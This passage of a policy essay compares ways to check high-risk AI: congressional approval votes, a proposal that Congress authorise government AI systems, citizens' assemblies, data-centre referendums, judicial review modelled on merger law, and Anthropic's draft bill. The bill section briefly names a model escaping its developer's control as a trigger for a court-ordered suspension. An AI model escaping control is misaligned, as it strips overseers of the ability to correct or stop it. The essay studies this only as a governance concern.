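The November 2026 elections show how much it matters whether Congress must approve a presidential power or vote to end it. Democrats won 56 Senate seats, and The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) called their House majority the largest since 1990. By early December, CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset* put the House at 260 Democrats to 173 Republicans, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come. If everyone votes with their party, Democrats will be about 30 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Under an approval rule, either house could end a presidential power by doing nothing.

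Members of Congress sometimes vote against their party, but a veto makes this less likely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* points out that in January 2026 the House failed to override vetoes of two bills that had passed by more than two-thirds. Many Republicans who had voted for the bills switched sides after the president vetoed them. The margin on a first vote is therefore a poor guide to whether Congress could override a veto.

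Some members of Congress want to change the default. A bill from Senator Paul's office (2024) would end an emergency unless Congress enacted a resolution approving its renewal, and Representative Roy's office's *ARTICLE ONE Act* would also require congressional approval. The idea has had support from both parties. The Foundation for American Innovation's witness recalled a Senate committee approving an earlier version by voice vote, with no member objecting to the principle. But a president can veto the reform too, so Congress needs either a willing president or the same two-thirds majority that it has never assembled.

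Congress already has one approval power, since most government agencies lose their operating money when annual funding runs out unless both houses vote for more. Congress could use this power to refuse funding for a particular AI system. However, a president who objects can veto the entire spending bill, and a dispute over one system could then shut down unrelated public services.

An approval rule also has to specify how large a majority is needed. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so without a special procedure 41 senators could block an approval that most of Congress supports. Ackerman would raise the required majority gradually as an emergency goes on, but the Senate's ordinary rules would require a large one from the first day.

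### Approval votes during COVID-19

Several American states changed their default rules during the pandemic. Pennsylvania faced a problem similar to the one in *Chadha*. In June 2020 its legislature voted to end Governor Tom Wolf's COVID-19 emergency, but the state's Supreme Court held that the resolution had to go to the governor, who could veto it. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the governor cannot veto the legislature's decision.

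The reform's effects went beyond COVID-19. Wolf had kept an opioid overdose emergency in place since 2018, and it lapsed in August 2021 because legislative leaders declined to extend it, with no vote needed to end it. Supporters of the reform can argue that an emergency lasting more than three years had become ordinary policy and belonged in ordinary law. Opponents can reply that people were still dying from overdoses and that the legislature should have had to say openly that it wanted the emergency to end.

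Kentucky shows that an approval vote can be quick. A 2021 law made many of the governor's emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature extended them. After the state's Supreme Court sided with the legislature that August, Governor Andy Beshear called a special session, which lasted three days. Legislators extended the state of emergency until January 2022 but ended the statewide mask requirement in schools, while COVID-19 patients were filling the state's hospitals. The procedure let legislators keep some measures and reject others. Its speed answers the objection that legislatures are slow, but does not improve legislators' judgment of the health risk.

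Governors can try to get around a legislature's veto by declaring a new emergency. When Wisconsin's legislature revoked Governor Tony Evers' emergency in February 2021, he declared a new one the same day. The state's Supreme Court ruled in March that he could not keep declaring emergencies over the same pandemic without the legislature. An approval rule for AI would need a similar restriction, or an agency could keep a system running by renaming it. It would also need to allow for legislatures that rarely meet. In Texas, the regular session lasts 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call a special one.

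In a parliamentary system, an approval vote is less likely to go against the government. Under the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020, the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to continue the Act's temporary powers. If it voted no, ministers had 21 days to end them. The Commons renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. The government had a large majority, and the main opposition party had little wish to end the powers during a pandemic.

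The votes still had some influence, since ministers gave up a number of powers before the later renewals. But members could only accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole, and most lockdown rules were made under a different law, from 1984. That law let ministers bring urgent rules into force immediately, though the rules lapsed after 28 days unless both houses approved them. People had often lived under a rule for weeks before Parliament voted on it. An approval vote on AI should therefore cover the powers that matter most and come before a system is too embedded to remove.

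### Congress and the government's own AI systems

An approval vote is most useful where the executive would otherwise be checking itself. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that the US government should need Congress's permission before it uses AI for the work most open to abuse. He notes that presidents depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an illegal order and have reason to, because obeying could send them to prison or damage their reputations. An AI system built only to obey would not face these consequences, and a single system might eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate votes on who runs a department, so O'Keefe thinks Congress should also have a say over an AI system that does the department's work.

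Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country. It would then ban AI from these uses unless a statute allowed it. From the start, the ban would exempt development and testing, as well as types of system that seem unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI tools. Officials who wilfully broke the ban and companies that wilfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

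An agency that wanted to use a system would get generous funding to build and test a prototype, and would brief the relevant committees during that work. The president would then send Congress a proposal describing the model, its safeguards and its test results. The proposal would also state who could use the system, for what, and which changes the agency could make later. Congress could amend it, for example by adding reporting duties or limiting the scale of use. Both houses would then vote on an ordinary bill, and the president would sign it. The ban would still apply to every system that Congress had not approved.

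O'Keefe illustrates the danger with a system that combines information the government already holds lawfully, such as security camera footage, purchased data and mortgage applications. The system looks for crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of real offences. A government could use it against political opponents but not allies, and those prosecuted would struggle to prove they had been singled out. Each step might be legal, so a rule requiring the system to obey the law would not prevent this.

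He also argues that Congress cannot write good rules for every such system in advance, because developers make too many choices that affect how a system behaves. Members would find it easier to assess a specific proposal with test results attached. He compares this with a confirmation hearing, where senators judge a nominee's record and character without a legal definition of good character. The comparison is helpful but somewhat overstates how much senators rely on hearings, since many vote with their party whatever the hearing reveals.

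The proposal requires the side that wants the power to get permission from Congress. With the seats won in November 2026, the House alone could refuse. But once Congress passes an approval, the president regains the advantage, because withdrawing permission would take another law. The president could veto that law, and opponents would again need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. O'Keefe recommends end dates for particularly risky systems. Putting one in every approval would be safer, since Congress cannot be sure of correcting a mistake any other way.

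Enforcement is another weak point. The Justice Department would normally prosecute officials who broke the ban, but it is part of the executive branch and would probably use these systems itself. The president could also pardon anyone convicted. Companies may be easier to deter, because they would also face civil penalties, which a pardon might not remove, and could lose business under the next administration.

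### Gridlock, expertise and speed

O'Keefe thinks perhaps the most compelling objection is that Congress, which is unpopular, divided and often unable to pass routine bills, might leave agencies without useful tools. He accepts this concern but thinks it would be disastrous for AI to transform the executive branch without closer oversight. He adds that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and that Congress is still closely involved in buying weapons. These examples show that legislators can make detailed decisions, but not that today's Congress would make them on time.

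The proposal's narrow scope is a better defence. If Congress fails to act, a police or intelligence agency goes without a new system, while many other agencies can adopt AI as before. Delay leaves some crimes unsolved, but Congress can approve a system later. If a government has already used a system to disable its opposition, it may prevent anyone from taking that system away.

The opposite problem, which seems at least as serious, is that when one party controls the presidency and both houses, its members may approve whatever the president requests. The House majority that stopped the clock in 2025 would probably have voted for the tariffs if it had needed to. But the many Republicans who privately disliked the tariffs would then have had to support them openly. A party with a small majority can also lose such a vote if a few members defect, as happened in February 2026.

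O'Keefe concedes that Congress does not yet have the necessary expertise. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on new technologies. He would create a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, with a permanent group of specialists, secure computers and staff cleared to examine classified systems. It could run some tests itself and would scrutinise tests by agencies and outside groups. Members could also try prototypes there. He doesn't want Congress to rely on the executive's AI centre, since the executive would be the applicant.

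Most of CAIRO's staff would work for either the majority or the minority party, with some shared between them. O'Keefe thinks members are more likely to trust advisers from their own side. But each party might hire experts who support what it already believes, leaving members with two incompatible accounts of the same test. A single nonpartisan team would be more useful for factual matters, such as whether a system stays within its limits. Party staff are better suited to advising on whether the country should accept the use, since legislators can have a legitimate view on that without technical training.

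Congress has so far made only small moves in this direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus is informal and cannot compel companies to hand over their records. Committees have that power, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from them.

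In 2019 both houses of Congress voted on the border emergency within four weeks of its declaration, but the question was simple and most members already had an opinion on it. Reviewing an AI system's safeguards would take longer, and developers now replace their models every few months. O'Keefe would let Congress approve some kinds of change in advance, including maintenance and security fixes. An agency might also call replacing the underlying model an update, but this could change the system's behavior in ways that the original tests did not cover, so it should normally require a new vote or at least a new independent test.

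O'Keefe does not include an exception for emergencies. If a foreign government were attacking the power grid and an unapproved system could help stop it, officials would be tempted to ignore the ban. A brief provisional permission, like the first week in Ackerman's proposal, would give them a lawful option. It should not extend to prosecutions or domestic intelligence, where avoiding a few weeks' delay seldom justifies the danger.

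### Voting on a single company's model

A legislature could also vote on private companies' models, much as Finland's parliament has voted on nuclear reactors. Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a company that wanted to build a reactor first needed the government to decide that the project was for the overall good of society. The local council had to agree, the safety authority gave a preliminary assessment, and parliament could then accept or reject the government's decision but not amend it. Parliament rejected a fifth reactor by 107 votes to 90 in 1993 and approved one by 107 to 92 in 2002. Engineers examined the detailed design later, when the company applied for a construction licence.

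This arrangement gave legislators the political decision and left the technical one to specialists. But Finland has built only a handful of reactors, each of which runs for decades, while frontier developers release several models a year. A parliament that voted on each model would soon approve them in batches without reading the evidence. A vote on one company's product also encourages that company to lobby members for it and its competitors to lobby against it. Members would have trouble separating the safety of a model from the jobs or donations its developer brings to their districts.

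In April 2024 the US Congress voted by large majorities for a law against a single product, TikTok. The law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or see the app banned. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He repeatedly extended the delay while his administration arranged a sale, and TikTok kept operating. Even with the Court's support, Congress could not make the executive enforce the ban.

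For private models, a legislature would do better to vote on categories. It could decide, for example, that anyone publishing the weights of a model with certain abilities needs a licence, or that companies must show an independent body that they can contain a model before using it internally. The same rules would then apply to every developer, and another body could judge whether a particular model met them. A vote on a single system makes more sense when the government is the user, because there are fewer such systems and overseeing the executive is part of the legislature's job.

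### When general rules give too much away

A legislature that writes only general rules risks handing over the decision while appearing to make it. This can happen if a law says that developers must take "reasonable" precautions and lets an agency or minister define them. The 470 emergency provisions that the Senate committee found in the 1970s had accumulated in this way. Several pending AI bills would require reports to Congress, which keep members informed but do not let them reverse what an agency has done.

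A legislature can delegate the details and still keep some control over them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can change that threshold, but the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. The US Supreme Court has ruled that Congress cannot use this kind of legislative veto. The procedure allows quick technical adjustments, but it also lets a change through if legislators are not paying attention.

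The agency could therefore be allowed to tighten a safety rule unless the legislature objects, but it should need an approval vote to loosen one, for instance by raising the threshold so that fewer models need review. In the United States, Congress would have to give that approval by passing an ordinary law. An end date on the whole system of regulation would be riskier, because if Congress failed to renew it, the agency would lose its powers and developers would be free to deploy.

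## Citizens' assemblies and referendums

Legislators who set a safety threshold for AI decide how much risk other people should bear, often under pressure from lobbyists and party leaders. A citizens' assembly puts that question to residents chosen by lot, who don't face re-election, while a referendum puts it to all voters. Governments have used both on subjects as divisive as abortion and nuclear power.

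### How an assembly works

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly on AI that a public university in Lausanne ran over two weekends in November 2025. The national statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the people contacted, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and free to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of them in a lottery weighted to match the population in age, sex, education and political views.

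The members agreed rules for their discussions, then questioned experts and two members of parliament. In small groups they listed the issues that worried them and narrowed these to five. On the last day they debated draft proposals together, settled disagreements by vote and edited the final text. Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The proposals had no legal force, and none named a kind of system that Switzerland should ban.

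A lottery does not remove self-selection, since only about 2.5% of those invited were willing to attend. People who placed themselves on the political right made up 11% of those who answered the questionnaire but 7% of the volunteers. The weighted draw raised their share only to 8%.

What happens to the recommendations of a citizens' assembly depends on the law or on a politician's promise. Most governments can ignore them. In Belgium's German-speaking region, parliament has to debate them and give reasons for rejecting any.

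### Ireland and France

Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so a referendum is the obvious next step for an assembly's proposal. Its Constitutional Convention had 66 members drawn by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of the members voted to allow same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters agreed in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion, and 64% backed making it lawful for any reason, in most cases up to a time limit. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's report. In May 2018, 18 months after the assembly began work on abortion, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

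The government still decided what to put to the voters. In 2024 it held referendums on two subjects that another assembly had considered, the definition of the family and the constitution's passage on women's duties in the home. The government wrote its own wording, which was weaker on support for carers than the assembly had wanted. Voters rejected both amendments, with 68% voting against the first and 74% against the second.

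France gave its Citizens' Convention on Climate a much broader task. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot looked for fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. President Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly through regulations. The members made 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three. The environmental news site Reporterre found that by March 2021 the government had adopted about 10% unchanged, weakened 37% and rejected the rest. Ministers claimed a far higher share because they counted partly adopted proposals. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

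One reason for the difference is that same-sex marriage and abortion could each be put to the whole country as a yes-or-no question. The French proposals went to ministries and parliament one by one, and industries could lobby against each. An assembly on AI would therefore do better with a narrow question and a law passed beforehand that specifies what happens to its answer.

In 2017, South Korea used a citizens' panel to decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The government paused construction for three months while the panel studied the arguments and then met for three days. Of the 471 citizens who completed the process, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors. The government complied, although President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on abandoning them. This is probably the closest precedent for letting a randomly chosen group veto one high-risk project, but construction could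 wait, and most of the evidence was public.

### What has been tried on AI

AI companies have run the largest exercises. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI on one of them, reviews several in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026).

| Exercise | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model's behaviour | Anthropic trained a test model on them, and some of its outputs were less biased than those of the standard model |
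| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Grants to 10 teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to try ways of gathering public views | Prototypes |
| Meta, Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups | Opinions for the company to consider |
| Meta, two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time discussed matters such as chatbots' transparency and data retention | Opinions for the company to consider |

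Anthropic's experiment went furthest, because the public's answers changed how a model behaved. But the company didn't have to repeat it. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself.

Public bodies have done less. The Swiss assembly, the clearest recent case, was run by a university, not a government. In Ireland, a patients' organisation convened a jury of 24 people in late 2024, and the jury called for strong regulation of AI in healthcare (The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). An Irish parliamentary committee has since asked for a full citizens' assembly on AI in its first two reports (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*; Fine Gael's *Government should establish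 Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day event in spring 2026, and the resulting report also recommended an assembly (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

None of these exercises could have stopped a deployment. The companies asked how a model should behave once people were using it, but decided for themselves whether to release it. The public bodies could only make recommendations.

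### Data centres on the ballot

American voters have had real power over a related matter, the data centres that house AI's computers. On 3 November 2026 they decided 41 local measures in ten states and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Other counts run as high as 47. Some towns banned data centres outright, while others set a moratorium, capped electricity use or required a public vote on large projects. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings for large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

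Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, vetoed the city's rezoning of four parcels of land for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and handed in 1,529. About 80% of voters then rejected each rezoning (WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*). In some places a petition has an effect before anyone votes. The mayor of Mason, Michigan, said a petition against his city's data-centre rules would have suspended them for five months, so the council repealed them and kept the option of passing new ones.

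Money did not decide these votes, which the data center industry lost almost everywhere. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports a claim by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that the industry and its allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in that figure, but the conclusion holds even if the true ratio was much lower.

The effect on AI may be small. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to add 38 gigawatts by 2027. A company can also build in another county and sell the same model to people in Wilmington. Voters there had a say because a data centre needs land and local permission.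 Companies can release a model without either, so a popular veto over releases would have to be at least national.

Austria held a referendum in November 1978 on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Voters said no by 50.5% to 49.5%, and the reactor never produced power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of the reactor. A referendum on deploying one company's AI model could similarly become a vote on the company's chief executive.

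### Why ask citizens at all

The best argument for citizens' assemblies and referendums is that expertise cannot settle some questions about AI. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) argues that most schemes for accountability or public participation leave out whether AI should be used in a field at all. In child protection, his example, specialists can improve the accuracy of a system that flags at-risk children, or its fairness between groups, without anyone having asked whether the state should rate families by risk.

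He proposes a national citizens' assembly to decide the purposes for which AI is allowed, and a successor that would meet at intervals as the technology changes. Other bodies would set rules for particular fields. The one for elderly care might include older people, care-home staff and owners, people who care for relatives at home and perhaps the companies that sell the software. Their decisions would be binding because, he warns, taking part can otherwise become a cynical way to dispose of people's concerns.

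Bogiatzis-Gibbons would seldom let citizens decide what developers may build, because anyone with a laptop and some coding skill can build many AI systems. That reasoning doesn't hold for frontier models. As he notes, large language models need so much computing power that a few big companies dominate the field, so a ban on building them would be easier to enforce.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues for an assembly on different grounds. Developers and governments each fear that a rival will race ahead if they slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but the evaluators would judge the companies against risk thresholds that the companies themselves define. Landemore and Tang doubt that this can reassure a competitor, and want an assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.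 Many people would probably trust it more, since only 10% of respondents in the Swiss survey trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly. It is much less certain that the US or Chinese government would accept its verdict.

### Speed, secrecy and control of the evidence

Assemblies are slow. Ireland took 18 months to get from the first meeting on abortion to a vote, and even South Korea's panel took three months. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats some delay as a benefit, because it gives people time to reach a decision that others will accept. That is reasonable for a product launch, which can wait, but an assembly would have been too slow to help during the three-day attack on Hugging Face.

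A permanent body could act faster. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative citizens who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would choose among sets of principles for AI models, but a similar one could rule on deployments. However, companies would have two years to get to know the members and lobby them.

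Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, since test results that show how a model could help someone make a weapon may be dangerous to share. American grand juries show that ordinary people can work in secret. A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, drawn at random and sworn to secrecy. They hold a binding veto over the executive, because a prosecutor generally cannot bring a serious charge unless 12 of them agree.

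Grand juries also show how such a veto can fail. The prosecutor picks the witnesses, and the defence has no right to present its side. In 2010 federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11. Grand juries can resist prosecutors, as several in Washington did in 2025, but a panel that heard only from an AI developer would probably approve nearly everything. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests a secretariat with experts from several disciplines, or hostile questioning of the experts who testify. An AI panel would need at least a well-funded opponent with access to the same test results as the developer.

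Organisers can influence an assembly without meaning to. At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the AI centre that ran the event gave the main introduction to the subject. Members ended with a more favourable view of AI, and one of their proposals called for lasting public funding of AI research, naming the university as a possible recipient. This does not show manipulation, since members rated the university's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and people may come to view a technology more favourably as they learn about it. Still, an institution that stands to gain from the result should not choose the speakers.

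Landemore's proposed online consultation would carry a greater risk of this kind. It would use the companies' own models to interview people around the world and draft a statement of what those people want from AI. She acknowledges that the output of such models can reflect more extreme values than most people hold and may understate differences between cultures.

### Thresholds or single cases

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that assemblies set values, acceptable risk and limits on what officials may do in an emergency beforehand. Afterwards, they could judge whether institutions had kept to those limits. Specialists would still diagnose technical failures. This division fits the evidence from Ireland and France, where assemblies handled moral questions and trade-offs well but needed many months.

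The threshold should describe harm, because a technical number can be a poor measure of what people fear. Many of the November measures applied to data centres above 25 megawatts, and The National Law Review reports criticism that the figure has no clear technical basis and relies on outdated facility sizes. A limit on training compute could go out of date in the same way. Britain's safety regulator uses a limit on harm, under which an industrial site should normally expose a member of the public to no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year. An assembly could choose a similar limit for AI, or decide that nobody may publish the weights of a model that could help an amateur cause mass casualties. Specialists would then have to design tests for whichever rule it chose, and a later assembly could check whether they had quietly loosened the standard.

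The law also has to give an assembly's answer some force. It could require the legislature to vote on the assembly's threshold within a few months, and make developers follow the threshold until that vote. A hostile majority could still reject the threshold, but would have to hold a vote to do so. Any ban that voters adopt directly should have an end date, because a rule that is hard to change would be a poor fit for a fast-moving technology. In June 2026 the Californian city of Monterey Park banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* notes that only another public vote can lift the ban.

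A citizens' assembly is suited to an individual case when the dispute is about the purpose of the deployment, the evidence can be made public, and waiting does no harm. For example, an assembly could consider whether the police may use face recognition at demonstrations. It would be poorly suited to judging whether a particular frontier model is safe to release next month, because that depends on confidential test results that even specialists find hard to interpret.

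## Courts as the body that blocks or reviews

A court can decide whether an agency may block a high-risk AI model, or it can review a decision that someone else has already made, such as an agency's order to stop a model or a deployment that nobody stopped. The choice between these roles determines whether the model stays in use during the case. If the agency needs a judge's approval to block the model, it normally stays in use until the ruling. If the developer has to challenge an order already in force, the model normally stays off.

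### What judges have done in crises

In 1942 the US army removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. The Supreme Court upheld their exclusion 6 to 3 in *Korematsu v. United States* in December 1944. The majority accepted the army's claim that it had no time to separate loyal residents from disloyal ones. Government lawyers had not told the justices about reports that contradicted parts of the army's account, and in 1983 a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction. But on the day it decided *Korematsu*, the Court also ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, who the government admitted was loyal, because nobody had authorised the detention of loyal citizens.

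The Court was firmer with President Truman, who seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown* the Court ruled against him 6 to 3, less than eight weeks after the seizure. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress opposes it. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power of seizure and decided against it.

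In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the US Supreme Court held by 5 to 4 that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could ask a federal judge to review their detention, even though Congress had passed a law to stop them. Lakhdar Boumediene had by then spent more than six years there. A judge ordered his release that November for lack of evidence. The appeals court in Washington later told judges to presume that officials had recorded their intelligence accurately, and after that detainees rarely won.

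During COVID-19, the Supreme Court at first left most decisions to elected officials. In May 2020 it voted 5 to 4 not to lift California's limits on church services, but that November it blocked New York's stricter limits by the same margin. Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg by then, so the change probably had as much to do with the Court's membership as with the virus. In 2021 and 2022 the Court ended a national ban on evictions and blocked a vaccination-or-testing rule for large employers because it thought Congress had authorised neither.

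State courts took a similar approach. Postell (2022), in *Emergency Powers and State Legislative Capacity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describes how Michigan's legislature refused to extend Governor Gretchen Whitmer's emergency beyond its 28-day limit. She ended it and immediately declared the same emergency again. The state's Supreme Court unanimously held that she could not do this, since the limit would otherwise mean nothing. In Wisconsin, the court threw out a stay-at-home order partly because the health department had skipped the required rulemaking procedure. Postell concludes that legislatures are better placed than courts to restrain governors. The Michigan case partly supports him, because the judges were enforcing a deadline set by the legislature.

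In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the emergency law President Trump had used to impose tariffs did not allow any. The House had voted nine days earlier to end the emergency over Canada, but Trump could have vetoed that resolution, unlike the court's judgment. Still, importers had been paying the tariffs for about a year, even though a lower court had ruled against the tariffs in May 2025. Trump announced replacement tariffs under another law on the day of the Supreme Court's ruling.

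Famous cases like these may mislead. Epstein, Ho, King and Segal (2005), in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, analysed the Court's decisions on civil rights and liberties over about six decades. They matched wartime cases with similar peacetime ones to isolate the effect of war. In wartime cases that had nothing to do with the war, such as ordinary criminal appeals, the justices were substantially less likely to side with the person claiming a right. In cases about the war itself, the researchers found no such effect, though they had few of these cases to study and could have missed a real one. They suggest that in those cases the justices avoid weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether the president and Congress followed the proper process. That explanation is a conjecture, but it fits *Endo*, *Youngstown* and the tariff ruling rather well.

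### Why judges prefer procedure to risk

Deference is a court's practice of accepting another body's judgment of facts or risks instead of making its own, and American law requires a good deal of it. A judge can set aside a federal agency's decision as arbitrary if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence, but is not supposed to ask whether the agency made the best choice. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court added that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A forecast of what a new AI model might do is a clear example of such a prediction.

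Since 2024, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. This makes them stricter about whether an agency has the power to block AI models, but it has much less effect on how they treat the agency's findings on danger.

Judges can assess procedure more easily than technical risk, because the documents show whether officials gave notice, heard the other side and explained themselves. A judge deciding whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen would have to choose between experts who disagree, and would bear some of the blame if the choice turned out badly. A ruling on procedure also leaves the final decision with people who answer to voters.

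A victory on procedure may not last, however. After courts blocked President Trump's first ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries in 2017, his administration rewrote it twice, and the Supreme Court upheld the third version. A similar ruling against an AI order might give a developer only a few months' relief, but it can force officials to publish reasons and evidence that others can challenge.

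### Merger control as a model

American merger law is the closest working example of a system in which the government has to persuade a judge before it can stop a private firm. Until the 1970s, the government often had to sue after the companies had merged. El Paso Natural Gas bought a competitor in 1957, and the government needed 17 years to undo the deal, even though the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1964.

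The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 introduced a notice requirement and a waiting period for large mergers. During the wait, either the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department examines the deal. If that agency has concerns, it can demand more documents and data, and the companies must then wait until 30 days after supplying them. The agencies make such demands in only 2 or 3% of notified deals. Companies that merge early risk fines of more than $50,000 a day.

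An agency that still objects has to go to court. The law bans mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so the agency has to prove only that harm is likely. It usually starts by showing that the merger would leave too few companies with too much of a market, which creates a presumption of harm. The companies then try to rebut that presumption, perhaps with evidence that new competitors would enter. If they succeed, the agency has to convince the judge on all the evidence that harm is likely.

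The speed of these cases varies. In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, and she refused within a month, after five days of hearings. The commission took almost ten months to win its challenge to a merger of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons.

An AI developer could submit its test results before deployment, and an agency would have a fixed time to examine them and go to court if necessary. The presumption may be the most useful part to copy. A law could presume danger when two independent evaluations show that a model gives serious help with biological weapons, and the developer would have to rebut that presumption. The judge would then have a familiar task and would not need to invent a standard for acceptable risk.

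A mistaken ruling can be harder to undo in an AI case than in a merger case. In 2007 a judge let Whole Foods buy a rival grocery chain. An appeals court found the following year that he had erred, but by then Whole Foods had already closed some of the rival's stores. A settlement in 2009 made it sell others. No settlement could recover published model weights, so any ban on publishing them should last until the agency has had a chance to appeal. Merger judges can also draw on sales records and decades of earlier rulings, whereas many tests for dangerous AI abilities are only a few years old.

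### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, news emerged that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill that would put a judge in control of any federal block on an AI model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of killing or badly injuring over 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

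Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would start the process by regularly examining the largest developers and their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers* reports that developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. Commerce could then ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. It could not order a suspension itself, and no other federal department, agency or officer could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use.

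The draft bill grew out of a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, but it omits one of the framework's four risks, AI that automates research and so speeds up the other dangers. Anthropic presented court enforcement as one option among several, and suggested that in the most urgent cases an agency might impose a provisional halt that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Anthropic also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its framework. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and the missing risk makes it harder to argue that the bill meets this condition.

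Another option in the framework would let an agency act only on listed violations, including a developer's failure to complete an evaluation, an evaluator's lack of time or access, and a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Judges would find most of these easier to assess than the draft's central question of whether a disaster is imminent.

Anthropic made a similar proposal in a 15 October letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, CNA reported. It argued that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model after a review finds a "serious risk", a phrase that sounds considerably broader than the federal draft's thresholds. Anthropic also opposed making developers build "kill switches" for entire models, and favoured narrower steps such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer.

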